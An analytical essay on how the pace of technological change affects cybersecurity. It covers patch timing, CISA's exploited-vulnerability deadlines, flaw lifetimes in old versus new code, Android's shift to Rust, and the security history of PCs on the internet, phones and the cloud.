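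A made-up example shows how the best time to patch depends on the risk of attack. Suppose a new patch has a 4 percent chance of causing an outage, this chance halves every five days as others report problems, and a break-in costs ten times as much as an outage. If an unpatched system has a 0.01 percent chance of a break-in each day, the best time to patch is after about 12 days. If the daily chance doubles to 0.02 percent, the best time is after about 7 days, and if it doubles again, after about 2. Above roughly 0.055 percent a day, it is best to patch immediately. Beattie's 10 and 30 days came from a time when attackers were slower, so they are probably too long now for a flaw in a machine that faces the internet. Waiting may still make sense for an office program that attackers rarely target.

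People who argue for caution usually cite CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 19, 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A delay of a few hours would have protected most customers. However, the update contained new information about attacks, not a fix for a flaw, and it also went to customers who had chosen to run older versions of the program. The lesson applies mainly to suppliers, who can send an update to a small group of machines first and check for problems. Waiting protects customers only if others install the update before them.

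Updates can also be deliberately harmful. In September 2025, someone tricked the maintainer of several popular JavaScript packages, pieces of code that programmers reuse, into giving up his login. The attacker published malicious versions, which stayed online for about two hours. That month pnpm, a tool that installs such packages, gained a setting that makes it ignore any version younger than a chosen age. Waiting a day would have avoided this attack, but not the malicious updates from the software company SolarWinds, which customers began installing in the spring of 2020 and nobody discovered until December.

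A waiting period conflicts with the need to fix a flaw like React2Shell within hours. Developers can avoid most of this conflict by exempting security fixes from the wait, as GitHub's Dependabot, a service that proposes updates automatically, does. This works as long as the software's maker says which updates are security fixes and attackers can't get a poisoned version labeled as one.

### Do government deadlines help?

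In November 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA tried to shorten the delay by ordering civilian federal agencies to fix every flaw in its new catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) by a stated date. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix recent flaws and six months for older ones, but CISA could set a shorter deadline in an emergency.

CISA gave federal agencies seven days to fix a flaw in Cisco firewalls that spies were using in April 2024. In Tenable's 2025 figures, the government sector took 116 days on average to fix it, and was still one of the three fastest sectors. Many federal agencies may have met the deadline, since Tenable's government sector may include state and local bodies that the order doesn't cover, and a few very late repairs can raise an average a great deal. But the average is not evidence that a seven-day deadline produces seven-day patching across government.

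It is harder to tell whether agencies would have been slower without the order. Qualys's curves improved between 2022 and 2024, as organizations got used to the catalog, but most of Qualys's customers are not federal agencies and faced no deadline. The first year's figures are also unusual, because CISA opened the catalog with hundreds of flaws. CISA reported in 2023 that defenders fixed KEV flaws an average of nine days sooner than other flaws, and 36 days sooner on systems facing the internet. Some of that difference must come from the catalog's information rather than the deadline, since defenders have good reason to hurry when they learn that attackers are using a flaw. Comparing how quickly federal agencies and similar organizations outside the order patch the same flaws would separate the two effects.

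In April 2026 the government also began to limit which flaws it analyzes. The standards agency NIST runs a public database that describes each known flaw and rates its severity, and many companies use it to decide what to patch. NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. According to Atkinson, they now prioritize KEV flaws, which they aim to process within one business day, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or considers critical. Other flaws stay in the database without a scheduled analysis. Companies with no analysts of their own will therefore rely more on the KEV catalog, which lists a flaw only after attackers have started to use it.

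## Does software that changes faster have more exploitable flaws?

A patching team falls permanently behind only if developers keep adding flaws faster than the team can fix them, so the speed at which software changes matters a great deal. This speed is also easier to measure than that of most other technological change, because developers keep a record of every line they alter. Researchers have found that new code tends to have more flaws per line than old code, which suggests that fast change helps attackers. But they have also found that attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code, which suggests the opposite.

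### Flaws in old and new code

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing flaws makes software noticeably safer. He could not rule out from his data that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years.

Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* using OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They collected 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, covering 15 versions, and searched the old code by hand to find which version introduced each one. Of these flaws, 87 were already in the code when the study period began in 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and the best-fitting model put the interval between reports at about 20 days at the start and about 42 at the end. Old code did become safer, but half of the old flaws took more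 than 2.6 years to be reported. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how many people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may come from waning interest.

The study's figures for new code are less clear. Within four years of release, people had reported 5.8 flaws per million lines in the original code and 6.2 per million in the code added by the next seven versions. Two of those versions contained many renamed files, which the method counted as new code. Without them, the figure for new code rises to 9.6. The original code had a thorough security audit shortly before the study, which makes it look better than ordinary old code. Versions with more changed lines did not have significantly more flaws, but a sample of eight versions could reveal only a very strong relationship.

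In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Flaws per line fell over time in both, although recent releases look better than they are because people haven't yet found all their flaws. The products became safer because developers repaired old code. In newly written code, flaws per line fluctuated without lasting improvement.

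Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws per line as OpenBSD at the same age. Firefox comes out every six weeks and OpenBSD every six months, but any of three other differences could explain much of the gap. A browser handles web pages from strangers all day, far more people use Firefox, and its maker, Mozilla, pays outsiders to find flaws in it.

### The half-life of a flaw

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated how long flaws survived in 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. They started with 5,914 flaws and traced the lines each fix changed back to the date when someone wrote them. This method is unreliable for a single flaw, with typical errors of more than two years, but the errors largely cancel in an average. The average flaw survived for 1,501 days, or about four years. Project averages ranged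 from 758 days for Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is based, to 3,169 days for tcpdump, a network tool.

The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so the same fraction of the remaining flaws disappears in every period of equal length. The share left after t days is e^(−t/1501). Half remain after about 1,041 days (2.9 years) and 30% after five years, so new code has 3.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) also gives this figure, as well as 7.4 based on the shorter lifetimes in Android and Chromium.

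Both figures probably overstate how quickly code improves with age. The sample contains only fixed flaws, and a growing project has more young code than old, so more of its fixes are in young code. Google's own simulation assumes that a codebase doubles every six years. If the 11 projects grew that fast and developers kept adding flaws at the same rate per line, a true average lifetime of 7.8 years would appear as 4.1 years in this sample. The half-life would then be 5.4 years, and new code would have only 1.9 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code.

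Code does seem to become safer with age, though. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws were younger on average than the code around them, which would not happen if old and new code were equally likely to yield one. Some flaws still last a very long time. Four of the five oldest in the part of their data with known dates were in Linux, and each had survived for more than 13 years. Ozment and Schechter could not fit an exponential curve to their OpenBSD data. The curve that did fit has a longer tail, so the last flaws take longer to find than a fixed half-life implies.

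When developers add flaws at a steady rate, the number in the product settles at that rate times the average lifetime of a flaw. With 100 new flaws a year and a lifetime of 4.1 years, about 410 are present at any moment. If developers write twice as much code of the same quality, the number rises to 820, so the faster pace accounts for the extra 410. If they stop adding features, the number halves about every three years.

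### Changing the language instead of the pace

Android is the best example of developers introducing fewer new flaws without slowing down. Programs written in C and C++ can read or write parts of memory they shouldn't, and attackers have long used these memory-safety flaws to take over machines. Languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of these flaws. Around 2019 the Android team began to write more of its new code in these languages and left most of the old code alone.

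Memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). Google reports that their share of all Android flaws fell from 76 percent to 24 percent, even though most of the code was still in unsafe languages. The old flaws were running out and few new ones were replacing them. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share was below 20 percent by late 2025.

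The same published counts and shares imply that flaws a safer language doesn't prevent, such as mistakes in access permissions, rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024. If they had grown in proportion to a codebase that doubles every six years, there would have been about 125 in 2024. So these flaws grew roughly as fast as the code, as one would expect if the pace of change determines their number.

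Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, against about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw in five million lines, which the team caught before release. Rust code is also young, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Even if its true rate were five times higher, it would be about a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. Studies count flaws differently, so the exact ratio matters less than the fact that Rust's rate is lower. For example, OpenBSD, also written in C, had only 6.6 reported flaws per million lines in Ozment and Schechter's data.

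Using Rust, the safer language, did not slow Android's development. Developers undid medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and reviewers spent about 25 percent less time on the Rust changes. A better tool can thus weaken the link between how fast software changes and how many flaws it gains.

### The honeymoon

A flaw helps attackers only once they find it. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied the "honeymoon", the time between a software release and the discovery of its first vulnerability. The study used a decade of data on popular operating systems, server programs and user programs, according to Black Hat's *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2011), a summary of a conference talk on the work. The honeymoon's length depended mainly on how familiar people were with the product. As summarized in Schneier on Security's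 *Security Vulnerabilities of Legacy Code*, attackers are more likely to find flaws in older, more familiar code.

This is compatible with the finding that old code has fewer flaws, because that study measures how many flaws the code contains and this one measures how soon somebody finds one. DSHR's Blog's *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2014) contrasts vulnerabilities with ordinary bugs, whose rate of discovery depends on quite different factors. Users run into ordinary bugs by accident, so most of them turn up early. To find a vulnerability, someone usually has to study the program, and few people have done so when it is new. Some models of discovery include this effect. The Register (2006) describes one in which the monthly numbers follow an S-shaped curve, with few finds at first because the product has few users and nobody knows it well.

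The React2Shell flaw became public almost a year after React 19.0 was released in December 2024. The newness of the code had protected users during this honeymoon period, but that protection ended all at once when the flaw was disclosed.

The honeymoon, the time between a product's release and the discovery of its first flaw, is shorter for products built from old code. Clark and colleagues, quoted in Java Code Geeks' *Application Security*, found that reused code contributed heavily to both how quickly flaws were discovered and how many there were. An attacker may have studied an old library for years before a new program uses it, and some products are vulnerable to a known exploit on the day they are released.

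### Firefox's six-week releases

Mozilla moved Firefox to rapid releases in 2011. For organizations that dislike frequent change, it also keeps an extended-release version that gets security fixes but no new features for about a year. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared the flaws reported in the two versions. This comparison is the closest to a clean test of pace in this research, because the versions share most of their code and face the same attackers in the same years, but one changes much faster.

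The 2014 study found that Firefox's rapid releases did not have more reported flaws. Attackers needed time to exploit the newly released code in particular, which fits the honeymoon result. Shi and colleagues point out that this doesn't conflict with their finding that Firefox has far more flaws than OpenBSD, since the 2014 study compared Firefox only with itself.

There are two reasons for caution. Both versions share most of their code, so the test compares only a fairly small amount of new code. And in Shi's data the average Firefox flaw lasted 549 days, so a study done within three years of the switch must have missed many flaws in the newest code. The result shows that rapid release did not quickly make Firefox worse, but it is weaker evidence about the long run.

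Rapid releases could plausibly make software more or less secure. They leave less time for testing, and Mantyla, Khomh and colleagues (2013) cite early research in which rapid releases fixed a smaller share of reported bugs than traditional ones. But *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post about Mozilla's switch to rapid releases, argues that it helped overall. A developer who misses one release can wait six weeks for the next, and so feels less pressure to push in a half-finished feature. Security reviewers also get a steady flow of work instead of twenty requests in one month. Anderson's company that ships on Tuesday and fixes security in version 3 is rushing because the next version is far away, so frequent releases would give it less reason to rush.

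### Changing systems on purpose

Some defenders try to create a honeymoon deliberately. Moving-target defense means changing something attackers rely on, such as network addresses or the layout of a program in memory, so that what they have learned about it becomes outdated. OpenBSD's developers, for example, made the system allocate memory at random positions. Ozment and Schechter note that such measures make flaws less dangerous without removing them, so the benefit doesn't show up in a count of flaws.

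How often a system changes may matter less than one would think. Suppose a program can load in any of 65,536 arrangements, and an attacker who guesses wrong can try again. If the arrangement stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and succeeds after about 32,768 tries on average. If the defender reshuffles after every try, the attacker can't rule anything out and needs 65,536 on average. At ten tries a second, reshuffling therefore only doubles the average attack time, from 0.9 hours to 1.8. Doubling the number of arrangements once, without reshuffling, would have the same effect. Most of the protection comes from the number of arrangements, and some comes from wrong guesses usually crashing the program, which a defender can notice.

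Frequent change helps defenders more when attackers need a long time to learn a system before they can act. If it takes three days to map a network and the defender changes the addresses every week, the map is correct for four days out of seven. If the addresses change every two days, the attacker never finishes. But an attacker who can map the network in an hour has a correct map for 23 hours a day even if the addresses change daily. Each change also makes work for the defender, because legitimate programs and administrators have to find the new addresses too.

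### When does change help the defender?

The same arithmetic reconciles the two findings about code. Two hypothetical products each start with 100 flaws, and their developers find half of the remaining flaws every 2.9 years. One product stays unchanged for five years, while developers rewrite the other from scratch every year, introducing 100 new flaws each time. The table shows how many flaws attackers could find, depending on how long they need to learn new code.

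| | Attackers need 18 months | Attackers need 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged for five years | 30 | 30 |
| Rewritten every year | 0 | 98, falling to 78 by year's end |

When attackers learn slowly, the constantly rewritten product is safer, even though it always has more flaws, because attackers never catch up with the changes. When they learn in a month, they can exploit it for eleven months of every year, and the old product is much safer. The faster attackers find flaws, the more the number of flaws matters compared with how unfamiliar the code is.

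Faster searching by developers doesn't restore the advantage of changing the software. Suppose AI makes everyone ten times faster, so that developers find half of the flaws every 3.4 months and attackers need 1.8 months to learn new code. The rewritten product then has about 69 flaws when attackers are ready and 9 at the end of the year. The unchanged product has practically none after five years. It benefits more from better searching because rewriting keeps adding new flaws to replace those that developers remove.

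Real software lies between these extremes, usually nearer to the unchanged product. At least 61 percent of the lines in the last version of OpenBSD studied had not changed in 7.5 years. Only the newer code in such a system has a honeymoon, and attackers have had years to study the rest. Most ordinary updates therefore add flaws without removing the old ones or forcing attackers to relearn the system.

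However, old code is only safe if somebody has looked for its flaws and fixed them. Google's researchers showed they could take over the modem in a Pixel phone through the internet. Modems run large amounts of old C and C++ code that few outsiders have examined, so age had done little to make the code safer. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) reports that Google responded by adding a component written in Rust, without rewriting the rest.

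There are signs that discovery is already speeding up. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a monthly update with about two-thirds as many fixes as the 2019 figures imply for that whole year. One month may be unusual, and Android has grown since 2019, but growth alone, at a doubling every six years, would give only a little over 50 flaws a month. If people and AI systems are now searching this much harder, the honeymoon before attackers find flaws is probably shrinking too.

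### More code from AI

AI also writes a growing share of new code, which raises the rate of change. The effect on security depends on the number of new lines multiplied by the number of flaws per line. If a team uses AI to write three times as much code as before, it adds fewer flaws only if the AI's code has less than a third as many flaws per line as the team's did.

The choice of language can matter far more than the amount of code. By Vander Stoep's figures, a team could write a thousand times as much Rust as C++ and still add fewer memory-safety flaws. AI makes it easier to write in an unfamiliar language or translate old programs, so it could speed up the switch to memory-safe languages that worked for Android. But that switch would not help with other kinds of flaws, which in Android grew along with the code. React2Shell was one of these other kinds, found in a JavaScript toolkit even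 though JavaScript already prevents most memory errors.

More code also means more work for reviewers. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a large study of how flaws enter programs, found that it takes at least four changes on average to introduce a flaw, and that developers with heavy workloads made most of those changes, often during routine maintenance. A reviewer who looks at one change at a time can easily miss a flaw that only the combination creates. If AI multiplies the number of changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, more of these flaws may get through.

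AI-written code may also make the honeymoon less useful to defenders. The honeymoon helps partly because a program's developers know it well before anyone else does and can use the time to find flaws. If an AI system wrote the program and no one on the team has studied it closely, the team starts with little more knowledge than an attacker. It can compensate by searching the code with its own AI tools before release. At the faster half-life of 3.4 months, about seven months of searching would remove three-quarters of the flaws before attackers could see the code. With a tool that finds flaws in days, delaying release by a few weeks would do the same.

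## What happened in the moves to the internet, mobile phones and the cloud?

Since the mid-1990s, most companies and many households have moved their computing onto the internet, onto mobile phones, and onto machines rented from cloud providers. Each move changed far more than one program's code, and all three are old enough to show whether an early advantage for attackers faded.

The moves went at different speeds. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005. Smartphone ownership rose between the same levels in under three years, ending in 2015. Companies moved to the cloud more slowly. Amazon opened its storage service in 2006, and more than a decade later, the cloud's share of companies' total workloads had only just passed a quarter, according to Cyentia's *Cloud Risk Surface Report*, a study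 of 18,000 organizations.

### Windows PCs on the internet

A computer with no network connection is fairly easy to protect. In the earliest days of computing, according to Aspen Digital, an owner could lock the door, vet everyone with access and not worry much about insecure software. On a network, every other connected computer can reach the same software flaws. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, traces the attackers' advantage to the internet's designers, who put availability ahead of security and so left every machine that joined later with the same weakness.

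The Code Red worm exploited that weakness in 2001. On June 18 the security company eEye announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server program. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, dates Microsoft's patch to June 26, though Microsoft's own bulletin is dated June 18. The worm began using the flaw on July 12 and spread slowly at first, because every infected machine tried the same list of addresses in the same order. On July 19 a version appeared that chose addresses at random, and it infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

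Many of the victims probably didn't know they had a web server. The number of infected machines rose sharply around 8 a.m. local time and fell as people went home, whereas a working web server runs all night. Moore and colleagues suspected that these machines were office desktops on which the web server had started without the user's knowledge. The networks with the most infected machines, up to about 200 at a time, belonged to Microsoft.

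The owners were also slow to patch after the attack. Every day from July 24, Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 of the machines the worm had infected. News reports warned that the worm would start spreading again on August 1, but by then only 32 percent of these machines had the patch. The share reached 64 percent only after the second outbreak began. The sample excluded anyone who had patched before July 19, so these figures describe the slower owners.

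Two more worms followed. Slammer used a flaw in Microsoft's database program and infected most of its roughly 75,000 victims' computers within ten minutes. Some owners did not know they had the program, because other products had installed a small version of it. Blaster spread through a service that ran on ordinary Windows computers by default.

| Worm | Patch released | Worm appeared | Days between |
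|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 26, 2001 | July 12, 2001 | 16 |
| Slammer | July 24, 2002 | January 25, 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | July 16, 2003 | August 11, 2003 | 26 |

The owners had between two weeks and six months to act, far more warning than many victims get now. It wasn't enough, because each owner had to learn of the flaw, realize it affected them and install the patch. Healey also blames the uniformity of the machines. Nearly all of them had the same flaws, so a worm that could infect one could probably infect the next. He cites simulations in which cascading failures became far more likely once 43 percent of computers shared a single exploitable flaw.

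In January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft employees in a memo to put security ahead of new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of developers took training and searched the code for flaws, but they missed the one that the Blaster worm used the following year.

New default settings probably did more good than the search. Windows Server 2003 did not install its web server unless an administrator chose to. In August 2004, the Service Pack 2 update for Windows XP turned on the firewall, which blocks uninvited connections from outside, and urged users to turn on automatic updates. Healey counts Windows Update among the few defenses that work at the same scale as the attacks, since one company's effort protects every user.

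Windows XP had included a firewall since its release in October 2001, but Microsoft had left it off by default. Defenders could therefore have stopped much of this without inventing anything, so the worms succeeded largely because of the pace of change. Adjusting took about nine years, counting from Windows 95. By then Microsoft dominated its market, as Anderson's economics of new markets would predict.

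Large worms became rarer after 2004 but didn't disappear. Conficker began spreading in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and infected millions of Windows computers. WannaCry followed in 2017. A connected PC in 2005 was much safer than one in 2001, but probably still easier to attack than an unconnected PC, which a stranger could reach only by means such as an infected disk.

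### Phones

Apple and Google opened their app stores in 2008, and their phone systems avoided several weaknesses of Windows. A program on a Windows PC could normally read all of its user's files, whereas a phone runs each app in a sandbox that blocks access to other apps' data unless the user gives permission. By default, most phones also install apps only from an official store, whose owner checks the apps and removes harmful ones.

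Early attackers therefore disguised their programs as useful apps. Some secretly sent text messages to expensive numbers that earned the attackers money. In March 2011 Google removed more than 50 apps from its store because they carried malware called DroidDream, which used published Android flaws to escape the sandbox. Google also deleted the apps remotely from people's phones, which Microsoft couldn't do for the victims of Code Red.

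Android's weak point was updates. In *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015) collected data from 20,400 devices whose owners had installed a research app. Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7 percent of the devices were vulnerable to at least one of 11 critical flaws that affected Android regardless of the phone's manufacturer.

A fix had to go through several organizations before it reached an Android phone. Some fixes came from outside projects such as Linux, the core of Android, and new Linux versions took an average of 137 days to appear in an Android release. Phone makers then adapted the release to their models, and network operators often tested it too. Thomas and colleagues counted 301 makers and 1,460 operators, and found that the makers were the main bottleneck. The average device received 1.26 updates a year. By comparison,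 Windows XP buyers got monthly updates until 2014 for a single payment.

The shortage of updates explains only part of the exposure. The 11 flaws became known over about 46 months, or one every 4.6 months, while the average phone got an update every 9.5 months. If flaws had turned up at random at that rate and every update had fixed all of them, phones would have been exposed about 58 percent of the time. The measured figure is much higher, so updates must often have lacked the fixes or gone mainly to a minority of phones.

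The 87.7 percent could be too high because it leaves out devices that had received an update which might have contained the fix. It could also be too low because it leaves out flaws that existed only in one maker's phones.

Also, a phone that was open to attack was not necessarily infected, because an attacker still had to get a harmful app through the store's checks or reach the phone another way. Light Blue Touchpaper's *87% of Android devices insecure because manufacturers fail to provide security updates*, the researchers' blog post about the study, credited Google with reducing many of the risks and advised people to install apps only from its store. Google's review of 2018 supports that advice. It found harmful apps on 0.08 percent of devices that used only its store, and on about eight times that share of devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. Google can count only the harmful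 apps its scanner recognizes, so the true figures were higher.

In July 2015 researchers announced Stagefright, the most alarming group of Android flaws of those years, which could let an attacker take over most Android phones by sending a specially made video message. No mass attack followed and little damage is known to have resulted, but the alarm led Google to begin monthly security updates the next month.

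A comparison by Thomas and colleagues helps to isolate the effect of who controls the updates. They scored phones out of 10, based on how many were free of critical flaws, how many ran their maker's newest version and how many flaws the maker had left unfixed. Android as a whole scored 2.87, and LG, the best of the makers, scored 3.97. Google's Nexus phones, which got their updates straight from Google, scored 5.17, which is higher but still not good. All these phones ran the same operating system in the same years, so the shorter route for updates probably explains much of the difference.

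Since 2019, Google has bypassed phone makers by updating some core parts of Android through its app store. Since June 2025, European Union rules have required makers to provide updates for at least five years after they stop selling a model. Phones whose support has ended still miss the monthly fixes.

Phones probably ended up safer than the PCs whose work they took over. Expensive spyware can still break into an up-to-date phone, but most criminals have to trick the owner instead, as in the phone-wallet scams.

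### The cloud

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out storage and computing power in their own data centers. The provider looks after the buildings, the machines and the underlying software. Customers remain responsible for their own settings, passwords and programs, but they have often misjudged which parts they are responsible for.

Exposed storage was the typical early problem. Amazon's customers keep files in containers called buckets, and a wrong setting can open a bucket to anyone on the internet who finds its address, so an attacker needs no exploit. In 2018 Amazon added a switch that overrides such mistakes, and in April 2023 it began turning the switch on for every new bucket. Datadog (2024), a company that monitors cloud systems, found that the protection covered 79 percent of buckets, up from 73 percent a year earlier, and attributed the increase to the providers'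 defaults. Datadog (2025) reported that adoption was leveling off, as one would expect if the default protects new buckets and nobody changes the old ones.

Stolen keys were the other common problem. Programs use access keys, long strings of characters, to reach cloud services, and many of these keys never expire. Developers accidentally leave them in code and log files, where attackers look for them. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, earlier research found that long-lived keys are the most common cause of publicly documented cloud breaches.

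The 2019 theft of data on about 106 million people from the American bank Capital One shows how a cloud customer's responsibilities can be hard to separate from the provider's. A hacker sent a request through the bank's misconfigured firewall to an internal Amazon service, obtained temporary keys and used them to copy the bank's files. The bank was responsible for the firewall, but Amazon had designed the service to give keys to any program on the machine that requested them.

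Amazon released a safer version of the key service that November. It kept the old version available because removing it would have broken customers' programs. Six years later, only half of the virtual machines in Datadog's 2025 study required the safer version, and older machines were less likely to require it.

The share of incidents on Google's cloud caused by customers' wrong settings fell from 29.4 percent in the first half of 2025 to 21 percent in the second, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*. Over the same period, the share caused by software flaws grew to 44.5 percent and overtook weak passwords for the first time, according to TechRadar's *The cloud threat landscape is rapidly shifting*. The share caused by wrong settings could have fallen without customers becoming more careful, because a 40 percent rise in total incidents would have reduced it just as much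 if the number caused by wrong settings had stayed the same. In Red Hat's *State of cloud native security* (2025), a survey by a company that sells cloud software, wrong settings and known vulnerabilities are still the most common incidents.

The flaws in Google's figures were in software that others maintained, so Google could not patch them for everyone. Central patching, the cloud's main advantage, works only for software that the provider runs. In July 2025, for example, attackers broke into hundreds of organizations through new flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents. The flaws affected only the copies that customers ran on their own servers, not the version that Microsoft runs online. The same was true of the flaws used in a wave of attacks on Exchange, Microsoft's email server, in 2021. Microsoft's online versions may have had better protection or different code,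 but either way their users had nothing to install.

Relying on one provider also makes that provider's mistakes more serious. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a single stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations, including US government departments.

### Is the cloud safer than a company's own servers?

This question can't be answered from the most widely quoted figures, because they give each location's share of all breaches. In Verizon's 2021 study, 73 percent of incidents involved cloud systems (Korolov, *Cloud Security Breaches Surpass On-Prem Ones for the First Time*, 2021). IBM's 2026 study seems to show the opposite, with 30 percent of breaches involving data on companies' own premises, more than any other single location (Security Management, *Threat Actors Embrace AI*, 2026). The on-premises share was 20 percent two years earlier (Baker Donelson, *Ten Takeaways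 from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026).

Such shares depend on how much data each location holds. Thirty percent of breaches would be a good record for on-premises storage if companies kept half of their data there, but a poor one if they kept only a tenth. The IBM study also put the average cost of a breach at $4.56 million on premises and $5.38 million in the public cloud, but the kinds of companies and data involved may differ.

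Rates per company are more useful. Over 18 months, the security company Alert Logic counted an average of 405 incidents per customer in the public cloud and 612 per customer with its own servers, according to Dark Reading's *Alert Logic Releases 2017 Cloud Security Report* (2017). The customers weren't matched for size or type of business, so some of the difference may not be due to the cloud.

At-Bay, an American company that insures businesses against computer attacks, has more recent data on VPNs (virtual private networks), which let employees reach the office network from outside. Its *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) reports that businesses running a VPN on their own premises were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud VPN or none.

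Company size could account for part of that gap. In At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), companies with revenues above $100 million had ransomware claims about 4.5 times as often as those below $25 million, and larger companies are probably more likely to run their own VPNs. A company without a VPN may also have no office network worth attacking. That would be a real benefit of moving to the cloud, but it would be little evidence of whether one type of VPN is safer than the other.

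The trend in the 2026 report is harder to explain by company size. Among ransomware attacks where At-Bay could identify the route, 38 percent came through VPNs in 2023 and 73 percent in 2025. Ransomware attacks overall became about a fifth more frequent over those two years, which implies that attacks through VPNs more than doubled while attacks by all other routes roughly halved.

One criminal group, Akira, caused more than 40 percent of the 2025 ransomware claims, mostly at companies with SonicWall devices. Customers have to patch and configure these devices themselves. However, prompt patching would not have stopped every attack, since the attackers used stolen VPN passwords in one case that At-Bay describes.

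Two studies of American hospitals come closest to testing what happens over time when an organization moves to a new technology. *Dark Clouds on the Horizon* (Li, Kettinger and Yoo, 2024) found that hospitals that adopted cloud storage initially had more break-ins by outsiders and more accidental leaks by staff. The link with break-ins weakened over time until it was no longer statistically significant, and the hospitals with cloud storage eventually had fewer accidental leaks. Li and colleagues' explanation is that managers focus first on making the new system work and only later on its security.

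This is the pattern we would expect if the pace of change helps attackers, but the study has limits. Hospitals that choose the cloud may differ from those that don't, although Li and colleagues matched similar hospitals to reduce this problem. Some of the early increase could also come from cloud systems revealing leaks that would once have gone unnoticed.

*Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare* (Menon, Jung and Ngac, 2024) reports a more favorable result. In its preliminary analysis of data from 2011 to 2017, hospitals that adopted cloud applications were less likely to have a breach. The two studies may differ because the hospitals rented different services. The provider of a cloud application usually runs and updates the whole program, but a cloud storage customer still decides who can open the files, which leaves more room for mistakes.

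Companies that have moved only partway to the cloud seem to have the most trouble. FAIR Institute's *What Data Says About Cyber Risk in the Cloud* summarizes research by Cyentia, which found no sign that the cloud is inherently less secure. Companies that relied heavily on the cloud tended to report better resilience, but resilience may fall during the early and middle stages of a move. Most companies also had weak points that let an attacker cross between their own systems and the cloud. In IBM's 2026 study, breaches of data spread across several locations took the longest to find and contain, at 256 days compared with an average of 247.

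Company size also mattered in Cyentia's study of 18,000 organizations. Midsize companies operated more safely in the cloud, while larger ones tended to manage their own machines better. A large company can afford a good security team, so it gains less from the cloud provider's.

### Speed or design?

The table compares the three moves. Each time to adjust runs from the technology's arrival to the main change that protected most users without any action on their part. These times are rough because each adjustment came in several steps.

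| | PCs on the internet | Phones | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the move | From half to two-thirds of US adults in about five years | The same climb in under three years | A quarter of companies' workloads after more than a decade |
| Who gained first | Attackers, by a wide margin | Attackers, by a smaller margin | Attackers, mostly through customers' mistakes |
| Typical early attacks | Worms using flaws that already had a patch | Harmful apps using flaws that phone makers had not fixed | Open storage and stolen keys |
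| Time to adjust | About 9 years, to Service Pack 2 in 2004 | About 7 years to monthly fixes, and 11 to updates that bypass the makers | About 17 years, to the safer storage default in 2023 |
| Who controlled updates | Each owner, and later Microsoft | Phone makers, and later partly Google | The provider for its own software, the customer for the rest |
| Settled state | Safer than in 2001, but easier to attack than an unconnected PC | Probably safer than a PC | Probably safer where the provider runs the program, less clear elsewhere |

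Phones spread about twice as fast as the internet but had no equivalent of the Code Red worm. The move to the cloud was the slowest of the three, yet it took the longest to get a safe default for storage, although the risk was easy to understand. If speed of adoption were the main cause of the attackers' advantage, the move to phones should have gone worse for defenders than the move to the cloud.

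Design explains more of the record than pace does. Code Red and Slammer spread through programs that many owners did not know they were running, and the worms declined after Microsoft changed what was on by default. Android phones stayed exposed for years because the makers controlled the updates and had little reason to send them to customers who had already paid. The best evidence comes from comparing designs within each move, because the technology and the year are the same. Nexus phones did better than other Android phones, and the 2025 SharePoint attacks affected customers' own servers but not the online version. Central updates also shorten the adaptation lag for every user at once, which may be why phones could spread so quickly without a disaster.

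Three cases with no control group can't measure the effect of pace. We can't know, for example, whether Android would have had better updates if smartphones had arrived at half the speed. Even a perfect match between speed and harm would have proved little, because three cases can be ranked in only six ways, so chance would produce a match one time in six. The record does contradict the claim that the fastest change is always the most dangerous, but each move might still have gone better if it had been slower.

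The order of the moves also makes them hard to compare. Apple and Google designed their phone systems after watching what happened to Windows, so phones may have been safer because they came later. Pace and design are also not fully separate. Microsoft left the firewall off, and phone makers neglected old models, while competing to sell the next product. If that competition caused the careless choices, fast change did harm defenders, but through decisions that a company or a regulator could have made differently.

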